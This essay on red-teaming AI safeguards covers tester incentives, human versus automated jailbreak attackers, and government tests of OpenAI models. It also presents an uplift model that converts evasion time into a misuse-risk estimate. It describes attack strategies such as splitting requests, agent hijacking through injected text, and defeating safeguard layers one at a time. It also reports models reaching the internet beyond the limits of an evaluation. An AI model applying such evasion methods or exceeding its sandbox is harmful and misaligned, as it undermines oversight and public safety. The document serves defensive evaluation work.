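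Assigning families to testers ensures that each one is tried. If the developer in the earlier example assigns two testers to each of the five families, someone will try the weak one, whereas there is an 11% chance that nobody does if testers choose at random. The drawback is that most testers spend time on methods they would not have chosen and may be bad at. Their results will also understate how fast a misuser could succeed, because a misuser can use the easiest method. Assignment also covers only the families that the developer already knows about. It therefore makes sense to assign part of each tester's time, leave the rest free, and base the evasion curves on the free hours.

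Keeping testers apart stops them from all copying the first method that works. It also makes their successes more independent, which the Good–Turing rule requires. But the developer will pay several people to discover the same jailbreak, and testers can't improve on each other's half-working ideas.

Letting testers share their findings speeds up the work and resembles the way jailbreaks spread online, but it can narrow the search. Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against several models rise more steeply after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping testers apart at first and letting them share later. This takes longer, and only the first stage is suitable for estimating what the testers have missed.

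Automated attackers are programs that generate prompts, check the target's response and try again. They can work through many variations without tiring. They need computing power, a large number of queries and an automatic grader, and they may learn to produce results that the grader wrongly counts as successes without getting past the safeguard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out, which takes staff time.

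### People compared with automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared automated and human attackers on 29 scenarios in which an attacker tried to take control of an agent through injected instructions. Their automated attacker kept the more promising prompts and had a language model rewrite them, using up to 800 queries per scenario, and succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and for each scenario at least one of them succeeded.

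This result favours people partly because there were so many of them. Up to several hundred participants attempted each scenario, while the program had a single run and might have done better with several. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the program. People also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

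A red team usually has far fewer than 500 members, so the comparison with individuals is more relevant to it. If the best person and the program failed independently, at rates of 25% and 31%, at least one of them would succeed in about 92% of the scenarios (1 − 0.25 × 0.31). If the program succeeded only where the person did, adding it would not help. A developer choosing between them should therefore consider how much their successes overlap as well as their success rates.

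In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a training platform run by Dreadnode, the security company where the researchers work. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The success rate was 76.9% with automation alone and 63.1% with a mix of both methods. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, however, users who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

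However, the users chose their own methods, and people who can automate an attack are probably more skilled than average. Mulla and colleagues also inferred afterwards who had used automation. One of their rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of automation's apparent advantage may come from persistence. These figures are weak evidence that automation would help a given tester, and they do not show that it could replace a team of experts.

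People and automated systems seem to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs, which automated attacks can find when they have access to a model's internal workings. People have discovered some strategies that automated systems had not developed on their own, such as spreading an attack over several turns or splitting up the request. Nasr and colleagues' program tried many codes, languages, formats and disguises, but at a glance they saw no completely new strategy. Current evidence therefore supports using automation to search known families of attack thoroughly and relying on people to find new ones. This could change as the language models that drive automated attackers improve.

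### Planning for variety

Many early red teams had no plan to ensure variety in their tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research literature and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and early Claude models. It found no agreement on what a red team should test, who should belong to it or how it should report its results. Developers often set a broad goal, such as finding harmful behaviour, and hoped testers would explore many risks. But testers with limited time sometimes returned to areas where harmful outputs were easy to get, and harder areas may have gone untested.

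Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk "verges on security theater". They relied on public information, so they may have missed better-organised work inside companies, but their criticism still applies to any developer that reports only how many people took part and for how long. They propose questions to answer before, during and after a test, including what blind spots the team might have and whether its resources match those of a real adversary.

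Since then, large contests have become more structured. Both Gray Swan contests gave participants specific goals and written criteria for success. In the second, the organisers also showed the models to each participant under random names, so that well-known models would not attract most of the attacks. Afterwards, they sorted the attempts by strategy. The contests now also recur. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the indirect-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, run in partnership with AISI, its American counterpart and several major developers. Reflection, which develops AI models, is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the form that customers use.

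Participants in these contests still choose which models and scenarios to attack and which strategies to use. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this spreads effort unevenly and want to reduce the problem in later rounds. The organisers can say afterwards which strategies people tried, but they did not plan for each one to get enough attention.

Less is public about red teams that test safeguards against weapons misuse. Feffer and colleagues found that developers withheld specific findings related to national security as too sensitive. That is a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but a developer could still publish how many testers tried each broad attack family, how many hours they spent on it, and how many families produced only one success.

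## Pay, access and independence of the red team

A developer that reports 500 hours of red teaming without finding a universal jailbreak is claiming that people really tried for 500 hours. If the testers lost interest after the first hundred, or hoped to fail, the safeguards may be much weaker than they appear. Clymer and colleagues worry that testers who work for the developer or own shares in it may not want to hold up a release, and that any tester may get bored and stop looking for new attacks.

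Low effort by red teamers makes safeguards look stronger than they are, and it is hard to detect from the results. An evasion curve looks the same after ten hours of failed attempts whether the tester was inventing new attacks or repeating old ones.

### Paying people to succeed

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays its contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for maximising their risk score, the amount their results add to the estimated risk. It drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Contractors may not own equity in the developer or stand to gain substantially from the release.

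The wage keeps people working on a system that may have no weaknesses that are easy to find, and the bonus gives them a reason to keep trying. The rule on equity matters because a bonus can easily be too small to offset a fall in the value of an employee's shares. Suppose an employee owns $1 million of the developer's shares and expects a delayed release to lower their value by 2%. Finding a jailbreak serious enough to delay the release would cost that employee $20,000, so even with a $10,000 bonus they would expect to lose $10,000.

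One remaining danger is that testers hoard what they find. Within a single round they have little reason to do so, because an evasion curve that rises late earns a smaller bonus. But testing continues after release, and a tester may earn more by saving a method for a later round. If a tester finds two unrelated universal jailbreaks, either one fulfils every request, so reporting the second adds nothing to the current bonus. If the tester waits until the developer has patched the first, the second will earn another bonus, and in the meantime the developer will think it has fixed the only known problem. The developer could pay separately for each distinct method, even one that fulfils no new requests, but it would then have to decide which methods count as distinct.

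Testers may also focus on easy requests. Suppose the test has 100 requests, 20 for each of five stages of a weapons project. One tester fulfils all 20 requests in three stages and none in the other two, while another fulfils eight in every stage. The first has the higher total, 60 against 40, but only the second has made some progress on every stage. Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring testers instead by the smallest number of requests they fulfil in any category, which would put the second tester ahead by eight to zero. Testers could still choose the easiest requests within each stage, which gives them more freedom than a real misuser would have.

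Dropping weak performers may motivate the rest, but the developer has to be able to tell who is weak. Suppose a skilled tester takes 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the mean for the four people who completed Anthropic's public challenge, with an equal chance of success in every hour. After 20 hours, a tester has a 67% chance of having found nothing (e^(−20/50)). In a team of ten equally good testers, six or seven would have no universal jailbreak by then, and the developer might drop some of them for bad luck. Testers who expect an early review also have reason to avoid unusual attacks that could take weeks to work. A developer could reduce both problems by judging skill on an older, weaker system, where differences between testers would show up sooner.

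The bonus motivates testers less when safeguards seem strong. A tester who sees a 1% chance of earning $10,000 in the next week has an expected gain of only $100. Raising the bonus each week would help, but it would also reward testers for delaying reports of jailbreaks they had already found. The developer could also check effort directly by secretly leaving a known weakness in the test system and seeing who finds it. If most of the team missed a weakness that a competent tester should find in a day, their failure to find anything else would be poor evidence that the safeguards work.

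Scoring and pay can distort the developer's measure of how long a jailbreak takes. A contractor scored on speed gains by planning attacks off the clock, so a jailbreak that took a weekend to devise may appear to have taken an hour, which overstates the risk. A contractor paid by the hour is tempted to record hours with little work in them, which understates the risk. Activity logs can reveal idle hours but not off-the-clock planning, so the developer would have to ask testers about that.

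### What testers may use

Clymer and colleagues want testers to be able to do anything a novice misuser could do. Some of the access they propose only makes the test realistic, and withholding it would make safeguards look too strong:

- Any input. Testers may reword a request, split it into parts or add text around it. They may also combine useful passages from different conversations. Ordinary users can do all of this.
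- Outside resources. Testers may use whatever outside help a novice could find or buy.
- A cash budget. This is realistic up to the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' novice might have, and conservative above it.
- Information about the safeguards. Testers should know at least as much as a novice will. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at release, it should give testers the description beforehand.

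Testers also have some advantages that a novice would lack, which makes the test conservative. They get instant scores from the grader, and they can attempt the requests in any order, whereas a real project needs certain answers before others. If the developer imposes a realistic order instead, Clymer and colleagues suggest starting testers at different points in the sequence, so that someone works on the later requests even if nobody gets past the early ones.

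If the developer bans its own testers, they spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results vary more. Clymer and colleagues instead leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add to their recorded time the time needed to replace an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new one. These simulated bans lower the testers' scores, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

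Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak in seven hours but would have had four accounts banned, and replacing each account takes 20 hours. The adjusted time is 87 hours. If the developer switched off bans and reported seven hours, the result would be conservative but of little use for estimating how long an outsider would need.

Some realistic methods are illegal, such as opening accounts with a stolen identity. Contractors cannot use them, so their results could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues propose having experts estimate how much these methods would help.

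### Who does the testing

Developers can use their own staff, individual contractors, specialist firms or government institutes. The table gives a general picture, though individual teams vary.

| Testers | Skill | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Know the system well, but may share its designers' blind spots | Easiest to grant in full | Weakest, since they depend on the developer and may own shares | Easiest to maintain |
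| Contractors | The developer can select for a record of jailbreaking | Whatever the developer grants | Better without equity, but the developer can drop them | Requires vetting each person |
| Specialist firms | Build up experience over many models and combine people with automation | Can include details of the safeguards | No need for equity, but they want repeat business | More people and computers to secure, and possibly competing clients |
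| Government institutes | Can combine attack skills with national security expertise | Can include unreleased systems and unsafeguarded models | No financial stake in the release, but often need the developer's consent | Used to sensitive work, but may publish little detail |

Hiring the same testers repeatedly can both help and harm a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of testing by four private organisations. OpenAI has worked with its testers over many launches and argues that they learn more about its models and safeguards each time. That experience is especially valuable when a test lasts only a few weeks. But a firm that hopes to work on the next launch may not want to delay this one. The ban on equity does not remove that pressure, although the firm also has an incentive to protect its reputation for finding jailbreaks. A developer could reduce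 the pressure by agreeing several launches in advance and letting the firm publish its main conclusions, whatever they are.

Government institutes don't rely on fees from developers, but much of their access depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. UK AISI described its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in a September 2025 post. If an institute embarrassed a developer, the developer might be less willing to cooperate next time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its results as general trends, and its main comparison of safeguards shows that some systems are much harder to jailbreak than others without naming them.

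### What government teams have found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The AISI and OpenAI teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

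AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, fixed its policy enforcement and trained some classifiers further. Testing the complete product was especially useful because AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI says that by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account.

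CAISI tested for a different danger, an attacker taking over another person's agent. It found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought neither was exploitable. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks an agent through the text it reads. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack needed both conventional hacking and knowledge of language models, which supports hiring people with different skills, though the result does not measure how well safeguards prevent misuse.

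The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the figures behind UK AISI's 40-fold increase in jailbreaking effort. For the first system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For the second, AISI needed more than seven hours of expert work to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer, but did not measure this.

The first time is mostly how long it took to find someone else's jailbreak, while the second is how long it took to invent one. The comparison covers only two systems, so it cannot establish a steady trend, but it shows that a developer can make known attacks fail and force even experts to do several hours of new work.

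Using attacks from the earlier Gray Swan contest, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability, as measured by a science test, and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model will resist jailbreaks as well as the last one did, and needs to test again.

In 2026 AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI reports in its system card that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final fix worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified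 high-severity cyber jailbreaks found by other outside testers, which is useful evidence about those jailbreaks but does not replace a retest by AISI.

AISI had similar success with GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block them before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also says it dealt with everything the four private organisations had found. Fixing the reported jailbreaks doesn't rule out others, so AISI's forecast is probably the better guide to what a skilled attacker would find next.

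OpenAI had also run an automated search for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak from this search let the model solve 83.0% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. But the 0% applies only to that attack, and AISI's results suggest that skilled people can find others.

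OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much stronger resistance to jailbreaks. In a separate post, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. This is a large improvement on the company's own test, but a refusal rate doesn't show how long a person would need to get through. If each of an attacker's 20 attempts had an independent 91.5% chance of refusal, the model would refuse all 20 only about 17% of the time. Another test in the system card comes closer to measuring resistance to a persistent attacker, because it lets automated attackers adapt over several turns and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

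### Why deeper access changes the clock

AISI's testers had help that an ordinary attacker would not. For the 2025 tests, OpenAI gave them safeguard prototypes, models without safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. It also turned off account bans and sometimes individual safeguards. For GPT-5.6, AISI and the private organisations could see the monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled an exchange.

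This information saves work because it lets testers get past one safeguard at a time. Suppose a system has three layers of safeguards, and a random change to a prompt has a one in 20 chance of getting past each of them. An outsider who learns only whether the whole attempt worked would need an average of 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts to get past all three. A tester who can see which layer blocked a prompt might need about 20 attempts for each, or 60 in all, if the three solutions can be combined. Real attackers don't make random changes, and solutions can interfere with each other, but the example shows how much feedback can reduce the work.

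Deeper access is therefore a good way to find flaws that the developer should fix. OpenAI acknowledges that AISI found some failures that would have been much harder to discover from outside. A flaw hidden behind another safeguard may matter later if somebody bypasses that safeguard or the developer changes it.

But the more help testers have, the less a developer can infer from their jailbreak times about how long an outsider would need. As with hiring experts, it is reassuring if they try for a long time and fail, but if they succeed in six hours, the developer cannot tell whether an outsider would need ten hours or a thousand. Times from different tests are also hard to compare. AISI took more than seven hours in one biological test, six hours for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, and often only hours for GPT-5.6. The domains differed and the access may have too, so these times don't show that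 safeguards had stopped improving. Jailbreak times could even fall while safeguards improved, if each new team had better information than the last.

A developer that wants both to find flaws and to estimate an outsider's effort could use two teams. One would have deep access and look for as many flaws as possible. The other would have a novice's access and provide the times for the risk estimate. If both teams found the same jailbreaks, the developer could also see how much time the extra access had saved. Using two teams costs more, and the second may find nothing before release, but the developer wouldn't have to guess an outsider's time from that of a team with deep access. At a minimum, a developer should state what access testers had whenever it reports how long they took.

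### The security case against deeper access

Giving outsiders more access creates risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send requests to a model and see only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the model's weights, architecture and training data. OpenAI also calls AISI's access to GPT-5.6 "grey box", but the extra information it lists is about the safeguards.

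Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities elsewhere or tamper with it. Testing might produce ways around its safeguards that then spread. Evaluators might accidentally expose sensitive material, lose their login details to an attacker or keep their access after the work ends. The list comes from three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, including people from leading AI companies. Google supported the project. The list is a reasonable guide to what could go wrong, but it does not show how often these problems occur.

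The danger depends on what the developer shares. Someone who stole an evaluator's login for an unsafeguarded model would not need a jailbreak. The exact wording of a monitoring policy is less dangerous by itself, but it could help an attacker stay just within the rules. OpenAI leaves some details of its safeguards out of its public system card because attackers might find them useful.

The model being tested can also pose a security risk. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet and went beyond the intended limits of outside organisations' cyber evaluations. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incidents did not reflect ordinary use. One occurred while AISI was testing models on a simulated computer network. Such evaluations measure capabilities, but the same problem could arise in a jailbreak test of an agent, because a successful jailbreak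 also leaves a capable model with fewer restraints. The evaluator therefore has to secure the test environment as well as its own accounts.

These objections are better reasons to limit access than to refuse it. Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if a breach will happen. They warn that without shared standards, developers withhold access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information to do good work. A developer can also use security as an excuse to keep out testers who are critical of it, which is easier when nobody has agreed what level of access is normal.

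Much of the most useful access for jailbreak testing does not require the model's weights. OpenAI gave the private organisations testing GPT-5.6 a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. The model could stay on computers the developer controlled, and the developer could log every request and close the connection after the test. The testers would still leave knowing how to get past the safeguards, so the developer would have to vet them and fix what they found before the details spread.

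## From red-team hours to an estimate of misuse

A developer learns from a red team how long skilled people need to get past its safeguards. To decide on a release, it also has to know how much harm the safeguards would still let through. Clymer and colleagues convert that time into an estimate of harm with an uplift model, which estimates how many misusers would persist long enough to succeed. The result depends on every earlier step, starting with what the testers have to extract.

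### Writing the requests

The harmful requests have to represent what a novice would need to ask. Nobody can list every route to a weapon, so Clymer and colleagues suggest covering each stage of the project in realistic proportions. If 40 of a novice's 100 questions would be about one stage, 40% of the test requests should be too. Uplift studies, in which people attempt tasks with and without AI, can help set the proportions.

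The people who build the safeguards should not see the requests, because they might tune the classifiers to those specific requests. The developer may also hesitate to show them to testers, since a list of the right questions would help someone make a weapon. The developer can give testers less dangerous substitutes, but must then show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike, for example by training the safeguards to refuse the substitutes just as thoroughly.

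*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI built a set of 180 technical requests about weapons and cyber attacks. A jailbroken model drafted candidates, three other models rated them, and two outside specialists reviewed each remaining request. The specialists judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. They agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures have legitimate uses.

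FAR.AI wanted to compare models, so it wrote the same number of requests for every topic and avoided ambiguous ones. A set like this is less suited to estimating risk, because a novice also needs to ask about ordinary laboratory techniques, and safeguards may let those questions through. Suppose they let through 60 of a novice's 100 questions. A test of only clearly harmful requests would measure the time needed to evade safeguards 100 times, although the novice has to do so only 40 times. It would therefore overestimate the delay and underestimate the risk.

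### Grading the answers

Clymer and colleagues score answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's. This comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards, because testers don't lose marks for failing to extract information the model couldn't provide even without them.

The developer must also decide what score counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues set the bar at half of the unsafeguarded model's score, and call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it clears that bar on more than five of eight questions. Half an answer may be useless to a novice if the missing half contains the critical step, so this bar probably overstates the risk. But setting it much higher would mean relying on jailbreaks to make the answers worse, and the most capable models lose little. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their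 Capabilities* that 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's benchmark performance by an average of only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 33.1% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. They advise developers not to rely on such losses in a safety case.

Automatic graders make mistakes. Timm and colleagues checked theirs against 600 human-labelled responses. The grader counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes overall, and a third of those in biology. Missed successes make safeguards look stronger than they are. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the grader's errors were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of them would appear to work on about 73%, and would not count as universal.

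The human labellers were red teamers rather than weapons specialists, so they checked only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. A confident but wrong answer could therefore pass. A developer can estimate how often labellers wrongly accepted or rejected answers by asking specialists to regrade a sample of each, and then adjust the success rates.

### What testers know about the answers

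The choice among Clymer and colleagues' three submission rules affects the estimate as well:

| Rule | Effect on the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Testers don't know the answer and pay a heavy penalty for a wrong submission | Longest, and closest to a novice's |
| Testers don't know the answer and can resubmit freely, at most once every five minutes | Shorter, because the score reveals which answers are wrong |
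| Testers know the answer from the start | Shortest, because they can see at once where the model is wrong |

The first two rules can give very different results. Suppose a jailbreak makes one answer in ten wrong in a way that a novice cannot see, and acting on a wrong answer wastes three days. Over 100 requests, a novice would act on about 11 wrong answers and lose 33 days, while a tester who can resubmit every five minutes would lose less than an hour. A developer using penalties would add the 33 days to the evasion time, but would first have to guess that each wrong answer wastes three days. The developer should also count only the errors that the jailbreak causes, because a novice would lose time to an unsafeguarded model's mistakes anyway.

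In the main safety case, answers can be resubmitted without penalty. This rule errs towards overstating the risk, and it avoids having to guess how much time a wrong answer wastes.

### Bans and patches

AISI, which helped write the safety case, notes that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. The estimate therefore counts simulated bans as added time. For a given set of identity checks, the developer has to measure only once how long it takes to replace an account.

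Patching needs different treatment because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole request set in an afternoon, before the next daily update. A novice on a long project can use only a few answers a day, so they would encounter many updates. Clymer and colleagues therefore also run an update as soon as a tester has fulfilled as many requests as a novice could use in one day, which their safety case sets at three.

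Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day. A tester takes 48 hours to find the first jailbreak. After every five answers the developer patches it, and the tester needs eight hours to get it working again. The 100 answers make 20 batches with 19 repairs between them, so the total evasion time is 48 + 19 × 8 = 200 hours, about three quarters of it spent on repairs.

If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer will have few chances to see how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variants of one successful jailbreak and giving them to different testers. This makes the measurement less noisy, but the measurement then covers only the kind of attack that succeeded.

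A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. During a test, the grader shows the developer every successful jailbreak, but after release the developer learns of one only if its classifiers flag it or somebody reports it. A method that also evades the classifiers could keep working for weeks. In a fair test, the developer would patch only the jailbreaks it would have caught without the grader.

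### Combining the testers' results

The developer now has an evasion curve for each tester and has to combine them. Clymer and colleagues want the result to show both a typical evasion time and how the times vary, but they do not prescribe a statistical method. The hardest cases are testers who never succeed. Their times are right-censored, meaning the developer knows only that they exceed the length of the test.

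Suppose ten testers each work for up to 200 hours. Four fulfil the whole request set, after 20, 50, 90 and 140 hours, and six never do. The four successes average 75 hours, but this leaves out the six testers who failed. Counting 200 hours for each of them raises the average to 150, but this assumes that all six succeeded just as the test ended. If every tester had the same constant chance of success in each hour, the best estimate of the average would be the total time worked divided by the number of successes, or 1,500 / 4 = 375 hours. The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer treats the failures.

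*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The paper records how many attack strategies it took to unlock each harmful request, and keeps in its data the requests that no strategy unlocked. The curve shows the share of requests unlocked after each number of strategies. The area under the curve, up to the limit of the test, is larger when successes come earlier. For the ten testers, the area is 50 hours, which means that they finished an average of 50 hours before the 200-hour limit. This is equivalent to the 150-hour average, and it is a fair summary as long as the developer also reports the limit.

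If all ten testers fail, the developer has 2,000 hours without a success. The rule of three, a standard approximation, gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of about three per 2,000 hours, or one per 667 hours. At that rate, a success would take 667 hours on average, but 26% of testers would succeed within 200 hours.

Timm and colleagues apply the same rule to the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They tested four leading models in five domains and found none in 12 of the 20 combinations. For each of these 12, they report that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,200 on average. The figure is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so it reflects how far the researchers searched and can't be used to rank the safeguards in those 12 combinations. It also assumes that an attacker would search as they did, combining fixed techniques without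 adapting them to the model's responses.

The developer also has to extend the curves beyond the end of the test. Suppose a tester has fulfilled 20 of 100 requests after 40 hours. Extrapolating in a straight line gives 200 hours for all 100. The other 80 requests may take only a few more hours if the tester found a universal jailbreak in the 39th hour, but they could push the total well past 200 hours if the tester started with the easiest requests. The developer therefore needs to check how the tester got the answers before choosing a trend. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, which leaves less to extrapolate, and recommend cautious assumptions where a developer tests only from time to time.

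### The uplift model

The model compares the harm that misusers would cause with the safeguarded AI system and with no AI system. In the formulas below, both integrals run from zero to infinity:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the uplift, in expected harm per year.
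- R_none and R_post are the expected yearly harm without the AI system and with the safeguarded one.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- T is the time a misuser is willing to spend, and f_T(t) is its probability density, which describes how that time varies between misusers.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that an attempt succeeds after time t with no AI system, with the unsafeguarded model and with the safeguarded one.
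- r is the number of harmful requests fulfilled so far.
- Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unsafeguarded model.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests, which comes from the red team.

The printed formula for R_none contains p_pre where Clymer and colleagues clearly mean p_none. Anyone who copied it would subtract the risk of an unsafeguarded model, which would make effective safeguards appear to make the world safer than having no AI system.

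The red team's results enter through the last formula. With an unsafeguarded model, a novice needs r/Q days for r requests and then has a certain chance of success. Safeguards only delay the novice, who reaches the same chance E(r) days later.

The formula can give a novice with a heavily safeguarded AI system a lower chance of success (p_post) than a novice with no AI system (p_none). A sensible novice would stop using a system that hindered them, so a developer should never set p_post below p_none.

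### A worked example

The project that needs 100 requests at five a day takes 20 days with an unsafeguarded model. The red team's 200 hours of evasion add 50 days for a novice who spends four hours a day on it, so the project takes 70 days with the safeguarded model. Without AI it takes 120 days. For simplicity, we assume that everyone who lasts long enough succeeds, and that the time people are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. The share who last at least t days is then e^(−t/30).

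| Situation | Days needed | Share who last long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded model | 20 | 51% |
| Safeguarded model | 70 | 9.7% |
| No AI | 120 | 1.8% |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from about 49 percentage points to 7.9. With two attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the remaining uplift is an estimated 157 deaths a year.

Suppose the red team was slower than real novices, who need only 25 extra days to evade the safeguards. The novices finish after 45 days, 22% of them last that long, and the uplift is 410 deaths a year, or 2.6 times the estimate. A developer with a limit of 200 deaths a year would have released the model based on that estimate. The red team overestimated the evasion time by a factor of two, but the estimated risk is off by a larger factor because the number of people still trying falls exponentially with time.

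Testers who were bored, or who all missed the same family of attacks, could easily cause an error of this size. So could a mistake in converting hours to days. If novices work eight hours a day rather than four, 200 hours take 25 days, and the uplift is again 2.6 times the estimate even though the red team measured the hours perfectly.

Averaging the delays can be just as misleading. Suppose half of novices find a jailbreak online that keeps working and lose no time, while the other half need 100 extra days. The mean is still 50 days, but about 27% of novices persist long enough, and the uplift is more than three times the estimate. A developer should therefore calculate the risk for each evasion curve and then average the risks, rather than averaging the times first. The fastest testers then rightly account for most of the result.

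### The model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, without going through them one by one. Most of them seem more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it:

1. Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks. This is false for quick harms, and the model leaves them out, which understates the risk.
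2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. This is probably false, because a capable AI system may encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. If it raised the number of attempts by half, the uplift in the example would be 1.6 times the estimate. Uneven timing matters less, since it doesn't change the yearly total.
3. Attempts are independent. This is false if misusers share jailbreaks or learn from one another. Successes would then come in clusters, and later attempts would have a better chance than the model gives them, so it understates the risk.
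4. The AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This is also false. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, and AI can raise any of the three. A novice whom the system helped to choose a more damaging plan would do more harm than the model predicts. AI can also help defenders, which would push the error the other way.
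5. Novices make the same requests as they would to an unsafeguarded model, in the same order. This is false, because people whom a model refuses will look for a way around. They may skip the request, change the plan or find the answer elsewhere. They will tend to take the quickest route, so the model understates the risk, although letting testers start with the easiest requests compensates for some of this.
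6. Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more. This is false for anyone who expects a patch. In the example, a novice who asked all 100 questions as soon as the first jailbreak worked would need 12 days of evasion instead of 50, and the uplift would be about four times the estimate. Novices who cannot foresee their later questions would gain less.

Setting the daily number of requests at the most a novice could use, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, is not always the cautious choice. The example fixes the total at 100 requests, so a higher daily number shortens the project and raises the estimated risk. If the experts instead fix the curve p_pre, a higher daily number means the novice has made more requests by any given day, which can only add evasion time and so lowers the estimated risk.

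Skilled testers and generous rules raise the estimate of misuse, but most of the assumptions lower it. The final figure is therefore conservative only if the first effect is larger, which the developer has to judge.

### Where the method fails

The method works badly for harms that need few requests. Suppose a novice can use a published jailbreak instead of finding one. In the 100-request project, the novice still needs 19 repairs, which take 38 days, and the safeguards still remove about three quarters of the uplift. But if a harm needs five requests on a single day and would take ten days without AI, the novice finishes before the first patch and the safeguards remove none of the uplift.

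Clymer and colleagues also expect difficulty when many routes lead to the same kind of harm, because no set of requests can represent them all. They suggest testing a task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work, on the assumption that people who cannot jailbreak the model for that task probably cannot do so for the others. The developer would need evidence or expert judgement to support this assumption.

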